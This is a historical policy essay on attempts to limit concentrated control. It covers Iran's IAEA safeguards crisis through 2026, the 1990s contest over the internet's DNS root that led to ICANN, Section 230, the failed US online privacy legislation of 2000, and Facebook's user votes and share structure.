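Iran's full-scope safeguards agreement came into force on 15 May 1974, three days before India's nuclear test. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had failed to comply with the agreement by not cooperating fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

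The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes what followed. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025 and agreed in September on steps to resume inspections. It ended that agreement in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Its last estimate, for June 2025, included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. That would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month.

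On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call on Iran to provide full information and access without delay. Later that month Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) called the visits a key part of an interim deal to end the war. But in November Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

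Iran's stated reasons resemble Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, and its fear that others will misuse what inspectors learn. That fear is reasonable after two rounds of bombing, but it doesn't explain everything. Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, along with a rule that requires early notice of new plants. The agency still does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first told it about in June 2025.

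Iran could also leave the NPT, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. In November 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) quoted an Iranian member of parliament saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leadership.

The dispute also prevented agreement at the NPT review conference in New York in May 2026. This was the third review conference in a row to end without a consensus document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Delegates could not agree on a line saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked a narrower decision on how to improve future reviews.

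Even a successful conference would have required little of the five recognised nuclear powers. By the fourth draft, negotiators had removed criticism of the growth and modernisation of arsenals, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. They had also dropped the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the five for the lack of new disarmament commitments. The treaty's 191 members remain bound by their existing obligations and will not hold another review conference until 2031.

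## Who could have taken control of internet names in the 1990s?

The United States came to control the internet's naming system more or less by accident, because it paid the few people who ran it, whereas it had built the atomic bomb deliberately and guarded it from the start. By the mid-1990s internet names were worth money, and engineers, a government contractor, trademark owners and foreign governments all wanted a say in how they were managed.

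### How a computer looks up a name

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and people use names because the numbers are hard to remember. National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005) describes the system that links the two as a tree of directories, most of which only point to other directories. Suppose someone types www.national-academies.org:

1. The computer asks a nearby server, usually one run by the user's internet provider.
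2. If that server has no stored answer, it asks a root server where to find the directory for .org.
3. The .org directory gives the address of the server responsible for national-academies.org.
4. That server supplies the number, and the computer connects.

The root servers all give the same answers because they use the same small file, the root. Froomkin (2000) explains in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the master copy sat on a computer in Herndon, Virginia, known as the "A" server, and twelve other root servers copied it. Most providers used software that came with the addresses of these thirteen machines preset, and hardly anyone changed them. As a result, almost no one could reach a top-level domain that was missing from the file.

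Whoever edits the root can create a top-level domain such as .shop in minutes. Adding one can also be a political decision, as it was when .ps was added for Palestine. The root's editor can refuse to list a registry, the organisation that keeps the database of names under one top-level domain, unless it accepts their terms. The registry can then pass those terms on to everyone who registers a name.

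The root gives much less power over what people do online. Messages and web pages do not pass through it, so its controller cannot read them. Nor can the controller remove one website without removing the whole top-level domain it belongs to. Nobody has to use this root, and several companies ran rival ones in the 1990s, though few people could reach the names in them. Removing a country's domain from the root would cut off much of that country's traffic, but Froomkin expected that if Washington ever tried this, the root servers abroad would immediately stop copying the American file, so it would work at most once.

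### Postel and Network Solutions

Jon Postel, a computer scientist, decided what went into the root for more than a decade after engineers designed the naming system in 1983. In 1972, as a graduate student in Los Angeles, he had suggested that the network needed a "czar" to hand out numbers, and proposed himself. He later moved to the University of Southern California, where his small operation became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Postel chose the top-level domains and the people who would run each country's domain. He used an existing international list of country codes to avoid deciding what counted as a country.

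His authority rested on custom and the trust of other engineers, but the US Defense Department funded him. According to *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*, by Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky, a 1988 grant from the department's research agency was the first to use the name IANA.

In 1993 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, hired a company called Network Solutions to register names in .com, .net and .org. The company also ran the "A" server, but IANA still decided which top-level domains that server listed. The agreement would last until September 1998. Registration was free to users, and the foundation expected to spend about $1 million a year on it.

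In September 1995 the foundation let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each name. In *Reporting To God*, Maher, a trademark lawyer who soon joined the effort to reform the system, recalls that there was no public bidding. He says the company kept $35 and passed $15 to the government, and guesses that a registration really cost about a dollar. Maher opposed the arrangement, so his guess may be low, but the business was clearly valuable. About 120,000 names existed when the fees began, and 2 million by May 1998. At $35 each, 2 million names would bring in $70 million a year.

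Most internet names ended in .com, which was the only domain meant for business and was open to anyone. Many countries' registries were slow, expensive or restrictive. In February 1996 Germany had 9,000 names and Britain 4,000, while Network Solutions had about 250,000. Web browsers then began adding .com to any single word a user typed. By the end of 1996 about three-quarters of the world's names were in .com. The National Research Council calls this dominance largely a historical accident. Trademark owners helped preserve it because they had already paid to protect their names in .com and did not want to pay again in new domains.

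### The Geneva plan

Postel wanted competition. In 1994 he had written that more general domains were extremely unlikely, but by November 1995 he favoured creating many. His plan called for 150 in the first year, and in June 1996 he published a draft procedure for setting up new registries. Trademark owners feared a wave of "cybersquatters", speculators who registered companies' names to sell them back.

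That autumn Postel and the Internet Society, a professional association, set up a committee of eleven to find a compromise. Its February 1997 plan is usually called the gTLD-MoU. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Formation of ICANN*, the plan would have created seven new domains, including .store, .arts and .info, and treated .com, .net and .org as shared global resources. A non-profit corporation in Geneva would have managed all ten. An oversight committee would have included engineers, trademark owners and two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

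Eighty organisations signed on 1 May 1997, and Maher says that about 200 eventually did. IBM and AT&T did not sign. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Timeline of Key DNS Events*, critics complained that the plan bypassed existing governance structures, neglected individuals and small businesses, and concentrated power over names in a non-governmental body. Their complaints had some merit, since nobody had elected the eleven members and the oversight committee had no seat for ordinary users.

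The plan's main weakness was that its backers could not add domains to the root. When someone asked Maher who had authorised the committee to create domains, he answered "God", by which he meant Postel. He believed Postel only had to change a small file. But Network Solutions held that file, and a dispute that spring showed whose orders the company would follow.

In March 1997 a company called PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new domains. Network Solutions replied that only IANA could approve them. IANA then denied that it had any authority over Network Solutions or could create domains without a consensus of the internet community. Network Solutions turned to the National Science Foundation, which told it in June to add no new domains. The order also blocked the seven in the Geneva plan.

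A week later the Clinton administration told the Commerce Department to privatise the naming system, as part of a wider policy on online commerce. Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, led the work.

### 28 January 1998

Two days before Magaziner published his proposal, Postel emailed operators of other root servers and asked them to copy the root from a machine at IANA instead of the "A" server. Domain Mondo's *The Day Jon Postel Freed Internet Root* (2015) says he wrote to eight of the twelve operators and they complied. Tech Monitor reported at the time that he had redirected only five. Both may be right, because he seems to have approached the operators one after another. A 2025 message to an internet history mailing list, *Jon Postel's papers*, recalls that he began with those most likely to agree and had won over more than half when one operator told Network Solutions.

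No user could have noticed the change, because Postel's machine held an exact copy of the existing root. But most operators were now copying his machine, so he could later have added domains without Network Solutions or the government.

The US government reacted quickly. Magaziner called Postel and told him to reverse the change, and later reportedly said that he had warned of possible criminal charges. Froomkin finds it unclear which law Postel would have broken. Publicly, Magaziner told reporters that Postel had been perfectly within his rights to run a test. Network Solutions was more critical, and its spokesman, Chris Clough, told the Associated Press that the change had caused uncertainty about "who can authorize changes" to the internet's infrastructure. NANOG's *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003) reproduces the report. On 3 February Postel asked the operators to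 go back to the "A" server.

Postel called the episode a test of whether the root could move safely to a new organisation. An engineer who supported him said he also wanted to be sure the internet could carry on if Network Solutions stopped cooperating. But Simon (2002) published Postel's original request in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*. The request describes "a small step" towards IANA editing the root itself and does not mention a test or a plan to change back. Magaziner told Simon in a taped interview that Postel had suggested the word "test" on the telephone to save face. Magaziner was hardly neutral, but the wording of the request supports his account. Postel probably wanted to know whether the switch would work, and probably also hoped it would last.

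The root operators were willing to follow Postel rather than the company that held the master file, but Postel would not defy the government that funded him. Defying it might have split the internet in two. Most of the other root servers belonged to the US government or its contractors, so some machines would have followed him and others would have followed the government. Engineers dreaded such a split because the same name could then lead to different places depending on which server answered. It is therefore hard to imagine Postel keeping control of the root by himself.

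The Commerce Department had taken over Network Solutions' contract from the National Science Foundation. In October 1998 it made its authority explicit when Network Solutions agreed not to change the root without the government's written approval.

### From the Green Paper to ICANN

In his first proposal, the Green Paper, Magaziner called for a private non-profit corporation in the United States and up to five new registries. Network Solutions would have kept .com, .net and .org. The Commerce Department received more than 650 comments, and opposition was so strong that it never issued the plan as a binding rule. Froomkin doubts that the department had the legal power to do so, since Congress had authorized it to study and recommend telecommunications policy but not to regulate names.

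In June 1998 the US government instead published the White Paper, a non-binding statement of policy. It called on the internet's users and businesses to form a corporation themselves, which the government would then recognise. Government officials could not sit on the corporation's board. The White Paper also called for quick arbitration of cybersquatting disputes, which pleased trademark owners. The government expected its own role to end by September 2000.

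Magaziner later defended this design in an essay for ICANN. He describes one week, which he dates to January 1996, when pressure came from every side:

- the Defense Department's research agency wanted to stop overseeing IANA;
- the University of Southern California wanted to escape the lawsuits;
- the ITU demanded to take over;
- members of Congress insisted that the United States should never give up control;
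- more than 100 companies said they would not invest further without more predictable arrangements.

His account probably compresses several years into a week, but the pressures he lists were real. Handing the root to the ITU would have outraged Congress, and keeping it under US control indefinitely would have angered Europe. Few governments loved the plan for a private corporation with governments as advisers, but most could tolerate it.

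Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, drafted bylaws for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Four other groups submitted rival plans, one of them on behalf of an organisation that did not exist. Postel's side recruited ICANN's first directors in private and preferred people who had taken no part in the quarrels over names, so the directors knew little about the subject. That seemed acceptable because Postel would be the chief technical officer, and almost everyone trusted him. He died on 16 October 1998, after heart surgery, while the government was still considering the plan. The government still recognised ICANN on 25 November.

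The table compares what each scheme offered the main parties.

| Scheme | Network Solutions | Washington | Other governments | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gTLD-MoU (1997) | Would have to share .com, .net and .org | No seat on the oversight committee | A voice through two UN agencies | No seat on the oversight committee |
| Green Paper (January 1998) | Would keep .com, .net and .org | Oversight until 2000 at the latest | No seats on the board | Seven of 15 board seats, mostly for business users |
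| White Paper (June 1998) | Would have to admit competitors and obey the new corporation | Choice of the corporation, then withdrawal by 2000 | No seats on the board | Representation on the board, in unspecified numbers |
| ICANN in practice (1998–2000) | Kept the .com database but had to let rivals sell names | Final approval of every change to the root | An advisory committee | Election of five directors, in 2000 |

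Network Solutions benefited from the last arrangement. It initially refused to accept ICANN's authority, but in November 1999, under pressure from the Commerce Department, it accepted it in return for several more years in charge of the .com database. VeriSign bought the company the next year for about $21 billion.

### The election of 2000

The Commerce Department had recognised ICANN on the understanding that it would create a membership that helped choose the board. Milton Mueller, a political scientist who took part in these debates, says in an interview, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), that ICANN's lawyers resisted elected directors and delayed the vote. ICANN also cut the number of elected seats. In October 2000 about 34,000 people around the world voted online for five directors, one from each region.

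The winners included two outspoken critics. Karl Auerbach won in North America, and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, won in Europe. Mueller says the rest of the board isolated them and kept them out of decisions. New bylaws in December 2002 abolished the elections. The board could do this easily because, as Froomkin had pointed out in 2000, the elected seats would lapse unless the other directors chose to renew them.

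ICANN had some reason to be wary. Anyone with an email and postal address could join, so an organised company or government could have signed up enough people to win a seat. The 34,000 volunteers were also a tiny and unrepresentative share of the world's internet users. Even Mueller thinks the lawyers' fear of disruption "wasn't entirely unreasonable", though he believes they took it much too far. These were reasons to hold a better election, but ICANN instead offered working groups, comment periods and advisory committees, none of which could remove a director.

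### How Washington let go

The United States had promised to withdraw by September 2000 but did not. Officials did not trust ICANN to govern itself, and other governments increasingly resented a system in which one country had final authority.

At the United Nations World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, several governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over or oversee ICANN's functions. The United States said it would keep its role in approving changes to the root. The Tunis summit left control where it was and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting for open discussion that has no power to make decisions.

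The argument resumed in December 2012, when 55 countries refused to sign an ITU treaty that they feared would extend government control over the internet. Many of the treaty's supporters asked why Washington opposed such control while keeping its own. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The surveillance did not involve the root, but it made any American authority over the internet harder to defend. That October, the leaders of ICANN and other technical organisations called for ICANN's functions to become global more quickly.

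In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, as long as no government or group of governments took its place. The handover took two and a half years, partly because the department also required ICANN to become more accountable. New bylaws let groups representing companies, engineers, governments and users act together to block a budget or remove directors. Many American politicians and policy groups objected that the handover gave away a national asset, or that China and Russia would capture ICANN. The government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

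Those fears have not come true so far. In 2022, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's top-level domains. But ICANN is still a Californian corporation under American law, so the US government still has some influence over it.

The debate at the United Nations has become calmer. In December 2025 the General Assembly reviewed the results of the two summits and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum still has no power over names, and ICANN remained in charge of the root in 2026.

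### Was there a better alternative?

Froomkin's criticism was mainly legal. If ICANN acted for the government, the Commerce Department was making rules without the public notice and court review that American law requires. If ICANN was independent, the department had unconstitutionally handed public power to a private group. His best example was ICANN's compulsory arbitration policy, which gave trademark owners a new way to take names from the people who had registered them. Anyone registering a .com name since 1999 has had to agree to it. ICANN's defenders implausibly called the policy technical coordination.

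Froomkin proposed that the Commerce Department share the right to create domains among five to thirty partners, such as the European Union, other regional bodies and non-profit groups. They could take turns by lottery, so that no two created the same domain, and each could set its own rules. He did not want to give the root to a new international body, which might be no more accountable to the public than ICANN and would give a dictatorship the same vote as a democracy. His plan was the most direct proposal for limiting concentrated control, and it was technically possible. But he published it in 2000, after the main decisions, and admitted that trademark owners might be strong enough to stop it.

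Mueller was equally harsh at first. In an article he excerpted in Mueller (2000), he judged the policy of self-regulation flawed in conception and implementation. Reason's *I Think ICANN* summarises his view that the policy had only increased government oversight. By 2025 he thought people underrated what had happened since, because a body independent of governments did take charge of a global resource. Magaziner defends ICANN more broadly, pointing out that the lawsuits and political fights of the 1990s did not break the internet, which went on to serve billions of people. That counts in favour of the design, though the naming system had also worked under Postel, and nobody knows whether it would have failed under the Geneva plan.

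The Geneva plan was workable and had wide support, but it needed the US government's consent. The government could have consented by letting the National Science Foundation approve the seven domains in June 1997. Little else would have had to change, but the arrangement probably wouldn't have lasted. IBM, AT&T and members of Congress were already unhappy, and a Geneva body with UN agencies on its oversight committee would have been easy for them to attack.

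The better, more modest opportunity concerned .com, which Network Solutions ran as a contractor under an agreement due to expire in September 1998. The government could have invited other companies to bid for the .com database, as it had for the original contract, or set a price close to cost. People already knew that the monopoly was valuable and had been complaining about it for three years. The company would have fought back, and by 1999 it was claiming that it owned the registration records. But the government had leverage over its contractor and used it to win recognition for ICANN and competition in the sale of names, though it left the database with one company.

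Verisign still runs .com, and in late 2024 it renewed its agreement with ICANN until 2030 without competitive bidding. In 2025 it charged sellers $10.26 a year for each name, under a price cap that the Commerce Department still sets. With more than 150 million names, that comes to over $1.5 billion a year. Although ICANN has added more than a thousand top-level domains since 2000 and national domains have grown greatly, about two in five of the world's domain names still end in .com.

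## Why did the United States leave online business largely unregulated?

While officials argued over internet names, the US government also gave up the long-distance network that carried much of the traffic. The National Science Foundation had paid for this backbone since the mid-1980s, at first to connect six supercomputer centres. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes how the foundation moved the traffic to private carriers. In 1994 it chose companies to run four exchange points where private networks would meet. It also helped regional networks buy connections from carriers, and most chose MCI or Sprint. Every regional network missed the October deadline for moving, but the foundation closed the backbone on 30 April 1995 with little disruption.

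The foundation set no lasting rules on how large carriers had to treat small ones, so a large carrier could refuse to connect with a rival or charge it more. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (Kesan and Shah, 2001) criticised the privatisation and proposed ways to promote competition between backbones. Competition authorities used merger law against the main threat to that competition. They made MCI sell its internet business in 1998 before it merged with WorldCom, another carrier, and in 2000 they stopped WorldCom from buying Sprint. The companies that later dominated the internet mostly ran services on top of these networks, and different rules mattered for those services.

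### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message from one of its users, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing might therefore have faced less legal risk than one that moderated. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a provision to undo the ruling's effect, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

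Section 230 bars courts from treating websites and their users as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also protects them from liability when they act in good faith to remove material they consider objectionable. It does not protect them from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

Kenneth Zeran's case shows how much Section 230 covers. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave Zeran's telephone number. He had nothing to do with them. Soon he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, and sued it for being slow to remove the posts and for not screening out new ones. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected AOL even though it knew about the posts.

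The rule was hard on Zeran, but the alternative would have given every website a reason to delete anything that drew a complaint. The rule also helped small firms, which could not have afforded to check every post or fight many lawsuits. But Section 230 has little to do with concentrated control, since it does not limit a company's size or what the company may learn about its users.

### The 1997 Framework

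On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, part of the wider policy that also led to ICANN. Magaziner had directed this work too, with 18 federal agencies. The Framework said the private sector should lead and governments should encourage industry to regulate itself "wherever appropriate". President Clinton told agencies to follow these principles, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reports that Magaziner described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act.

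The Framework was not a law, and Congress or a later president could abandon it. On privacy, it warned that the government would come under pressure to step in if self-regulation failed. The government did still intervene in parts of the industry. In 1998 the Justice Department sued Microsoft under competition law, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The clearest test of the government's commitment to its policy was whether it would also protect the privacy of people 13 and older.

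### What the FTC found in 2000

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had studied online privacy since 1995. It asked Congress in 1998 and 1999 to give self-regulation more time. In February and March 2000 its staff examined two groups of American commercial websites: a random sample of 335 with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest. They looked for four practices:

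- notice, meaning that a site tells visitors what it collects and how it uses it;
- choice over further uses of the information;
- access, so that people can see and correct what a site holds about them;
- reasonable security.

The results below come from the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). Nearly all sites collected identifying information, and the rows on notice and choice and on all four practices cover only those sites.

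| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected information that could identify a visitor | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Offered notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Addressed all four practices, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a seal from a privacy programme | 8% | 45% |
| Let other companies place cookies, files that can track visitors | 57% | 78% |
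| Of those, told visitors about it | 22% | 51% |

Even the 20% figure came from a lenient count. A site could get credit for access if it let people update an email address, and for security if it claimed to take some precaution. The staff checked what sites promised but not whether they kept those promises. Many policies were also confusing, and many companies reserved the right to change theirs at any time.

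The FTC recommended a law that would require all four practices on consumer websites and have an agency write the detailed rules. Without such a law, the FTC could punish a company for breaking a privacy promise but generally could not require it to make one. As a Hewlett-Packard manager told senators that October, this gave websites a perverse reason not to post a clear policy.

The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to issue the report. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle objected that his colleagues had not weighed the costs of a law. He pointed out that some websites had stopped serving children because of the 1998 act, which one lawyer expected to cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. He also thought self-regulation was working. He calculated that, on the most comparable measure available, the share of sites addressing all four practices had risen in a year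 from 10% to 25%, and from 22% to 57% among the busiest sites.

The other objector, Thomas Leary, agreed in his separate statement that some legislation was appropriate, but he thought that clear notice would usually be enough and that the law should cover offline business too. Four of the five commissioners therefore wanted Congress to pass a law.

### The bills

Many members of Congress also wanted to act. On 3 October 2000 the Senate Commerce Committee held its third hearing on internet privacy since the start of summer. The hearing record, *S. 2928, S. 2606, and S. 809* (2003), covers three competing bills. John McCain, the Republican chairman, sponsored one with the Democrat John Kerry and others. It would have required notice and choice, but let companies use "opt-out", where they may use a person's information until that person objects. A bill from Ernest Hollings, the senior Democrat,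 would have required all four practices and "opt-in", where a company must get permission first. Wyden, by then a senator, sponsored the third bill with the Republican Conrad Burns.

Wyden warned against waiting for an "Exxon Valdez of privacy", a reference to the oil tanker that ran aground in 1989. McCain said everyone on the committee agreed that it was time to legislate, and he expected to send a bill to the full Senate the following year. AOL and Hewlett-Packard supported McCain's approach but did not want a general opt-in rule. Hewlett-Packard also opposed Hollings's plan to let individuals sue.

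Congress was about to adjourn for the elections. In two years it had considered more than 30 bills on internet privacy and passed only provisions on the government's own websites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

### Why the chance passed

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and chose Timothy Muris, a free-market lawyer, to run the FTC. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris 2001), delivered on 4 October, Muris said the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws" and promised 50% more resources for privacy and a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls. He said it was too soon to know whether anyone could write a workable privacy law. A recent law on financial privacy had made banks send "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", and the FTC's own advisers could not agree on how access should work.

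Muris's speech mattered because most people involved in the debate had expected Congress to vote on privacy legislation, probably in 2002, as eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* reported. But Congress had not passed a law even when his predecessor, Robert Pitofsky, supported one. The change of chairman made a law less likely but not impossible.

Self-regulation better explains the delay before 2000. Companies could show quick progress, since the share of sites with any statement about privacy rose from 14% in 1998 to 88% two years later. Part of that rise came from the sampling, because the 1998 survey covered commercial sites more generally and the later one covered only busy sites. Muris made a less careful comparison, between the 2% of all sites that had privacy notices in 1998 and "virtually all" of the most popular ones in 2000. He gave the figure for the random sample,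 62%, only in an endnote.

Internet shares had begun to crash in March 2000, and Muris argued that slower growth made it more important to know what a law would cost. But senators were calling for legislation seven months after the crash began, and Hollings later argued that a privacy law would help the industry recover by making people more willing to buy online.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 had a clearer effect in Congress than on Muris's plan. He gave his speech only three weeks after them, but he had spent four months on the plan and said national security was outside the FTC's remit. In 2002 Hollings, now the committee's chairman, won its approval for a new bill that required opt-in for sensitive information such as race and income, and opt-out for the rest. Gaudin (2002) reported in *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate* that the Senate was too busy with spending bills, elections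 and homeland security to debate it. The House had a rival bill that covered offline business too. Carlson (2002) explained in *Privacy Bill Teed Up for Next Year* that industry mostly liked it because it would cost companies little and protect them from liability. Smith (2002), in *Internet Privacy*, a report for Congress, records no further action on either bill.

The disagreement over how strict the law should be probably did the most to prevent one from passing, and it predated all these events except the first attempts at self-regulation. McCain's bill was the best chance of a compromise, but Congress would have had to pass it in 2000 or early 2001, before Muris arrived at the FTC and the September 11 attacks occupied Congress. Bush won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida, so the FTC could easily have had a chairman friendlier to legislation. Even then, a bill would have needed the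 support of the Republican House, and the Clinton administration itself had long preferred self-regulation.

### Europe had a law

The European Union had already adopted a general data protection directive in October 1995. It covered companies online and offline, and required them to have a lawful reason, such as consent or a contract, for using personal data. Companies could collect data only for stated purposes, and people had a right to see and correct data about them. Each member state had to set up an independent authority to enforce the rules. The directive also restricted transfers of data to countries without adequate protection, so in 2000 the United States and the EU agreed on a "safe harbour", under which American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow certain principles.

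American platforms still came to dominate Europe. Google handled more than 90% of searches in most European countries, and Facebook became the leading social network across much of the continent. Enforcement was one problem. In January 2014 the French authority imposed its largest fine to date, €150,000, on Google, which earned that much in about two minutes.

Stronger enforcement might not have changed the outcome. The directive governed how a company handled data, but it didn't limit how many users the company had or address network effects. A company with a popular service could usually get its users' consent, and compliance costs fell more heavily on small firms. Still, Europeans already had rights and regulators, so when the EU replaced the directive in 2018, it could build on the existing system and raise the maximum fine to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

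An American law might have had more effect on American companies, because the FTC was their home regulator. But McCain's version would have changed little, because California began requiring commercial websites to post privacy policies in 2004. Most sites wanted Californian visitors, so the whole country got much of the notice he had proposed. Hollings's opt-in rule might have slowed the growth of advertising based on personal profiles, which is why companies fought it.

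### How open was the window?

The chance to pass a privacy law in 2000 comes closer to passing the five tests than anything in 1946. McCain's bill was workable, powerful people in both parties wanted a law, and some of the largest companies would have accepted it. The 2000 case does worst on the test of whether the rule would have bound the powerful, because the version that industry would accept required little of large firms. A weak federal law might also have done harm later. Hewlett-Packard praised McCain's bill for creating uniform national rules, and Hollings's 2002 bill would have overridden state privacy laws. Either approach could have blocked the stronger law that California passed in 2018.

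Some harms were easier to foresee in 2000 than others. The FTC knew that most sites could combine the data they collected into profiles of individuals, and that advertising networks were already tracking people from site to site. That was enough to justify a privacy law. But Google was less than two years old when the report came out, and Facebook did not exist. The FTC mostly defended its proposal as a way to reassure shoppers, citing an estimate that privacy fears had cost online retailers up to $2.8 billion in 1999. It did not argue that personal data would help a few companies become too powerful to challenge.

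It did not need to foresee this for the law to be useful later. The FTC wanted Congress to write the law in general terms and let an agency fill in and update the details, much as Collingridge would have advised. Swindle also objected to this, because Congress would be approving "breathtakingly broad" laws without knowing what they required. His objection was reasonable, but a narrower law written for the websites of 2000 would soon have been out of date.

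### The case for leaving business alone

Supporters of the American policy can point to the internet's rapid growth, investment and innovation in the years that followed. *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* (Kende, 2025) credits commercial forces with these gains. Spending on internet advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999. New companies could start without a licence and publish what their users wrote without checking it first. Many of the world's largest internet firms were American.

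It is harder to show that the lack of a privacy law caused this success. The United States also had a huge market with one main language, more venture capital than Europe, and universities and companies that had worked on the internet for decades. Section 230 and the private backbone probably helped new firms more than the lack of a privacy law did, and Congress could have kept both while passing McCain's bill.

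The problems with this approach appeared later, when a few of those firms had grown large. Competition law still applied to them, but it worked slowly and did not directly address what they knew about their users. For adults' data, the FTC had to rely mainly on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In most of its privacy cases, including the one it settled with Facebook in 2011, it accused a company of breaking promises the company had written itself.

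## Could governments have checked Facebook's growth before 2014?

Several decisions in Facebook's first ten years, including the FTC's 2011 settlement, could have limited the company or Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive. Regulators made most of them. The company made two itself, when it gave users a vote and when it chose what kind of shares to sell.

### The users' vote

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and many users protested because they thought it was claiming to own what they posted. Zuckerberg withdrew the change and let users vote on a new set of rules. Under those rules, any later change that drew more than 7,000 comments would also go to a vote, but the result would bind the company only if 30% of active users voted. That threshold was 60 million people in 2009 and about 300 million by late 2012.

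The figures below come from the *Minnesota Daily*, the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Schrage's *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,654 | 0.3% | About 75% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against the changes | Adopted them |
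| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% against the changes | Adopted them and ended the votes |

When users approved what Facebook wanted in 2009, the company said it would ignore the turnout threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Its lawyer talked that year about lowering the threshold, but the company never did. When users rejected its proposals twice in 2012, Facebook called the results advisory.

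Facebook had a fair complaint about its system of user votes. AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) quotes the company telling users that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The campaign group Europe v. Facebook had generated 30,000 comments on the German version of a single policy, so a few organised people could force a worldwide vote that hardly anyone else cared about. Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the last vote, and fewer than one in a thousand took part.

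But the company had also set terms that no electorate was likely to meet. Users had one week to vote, and Facebook decided who counted as active. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* reports criticism that Facebook's definition included people who never visited the site. According to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, researchers had called the scheme "democracy theatre" before the first vote ended.

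eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued that Facebook was breaking its promises about how it would govern the site. Such a breach could have given the FTC a reason to act, but the argument was weak because Facebook had followed its own voting rules when it abolished user votes on its policies. A 5% turnout threshold would not have changed any of the results. To give users real power, Facebook would have had to let a tiny minority of them decide or build some other body to represent them, and no government asked it to do either.

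### One shareholder with most of the votes

Facebook sold shares to the public in May 2012. The new investors got shares with one vote each, while Zuckerberg and other early holders kept shares with ten. Some of those holders had also agreed to let Zuckerberg vote their shares for them. He owned less than a third of the company but controlled more than half the votes, so the other shareholders could not remove him or stop a purchase he wanted. He later testified that he could not think of any time when the board had overruled him. His testimony appears in a ruling from the FTC's later lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

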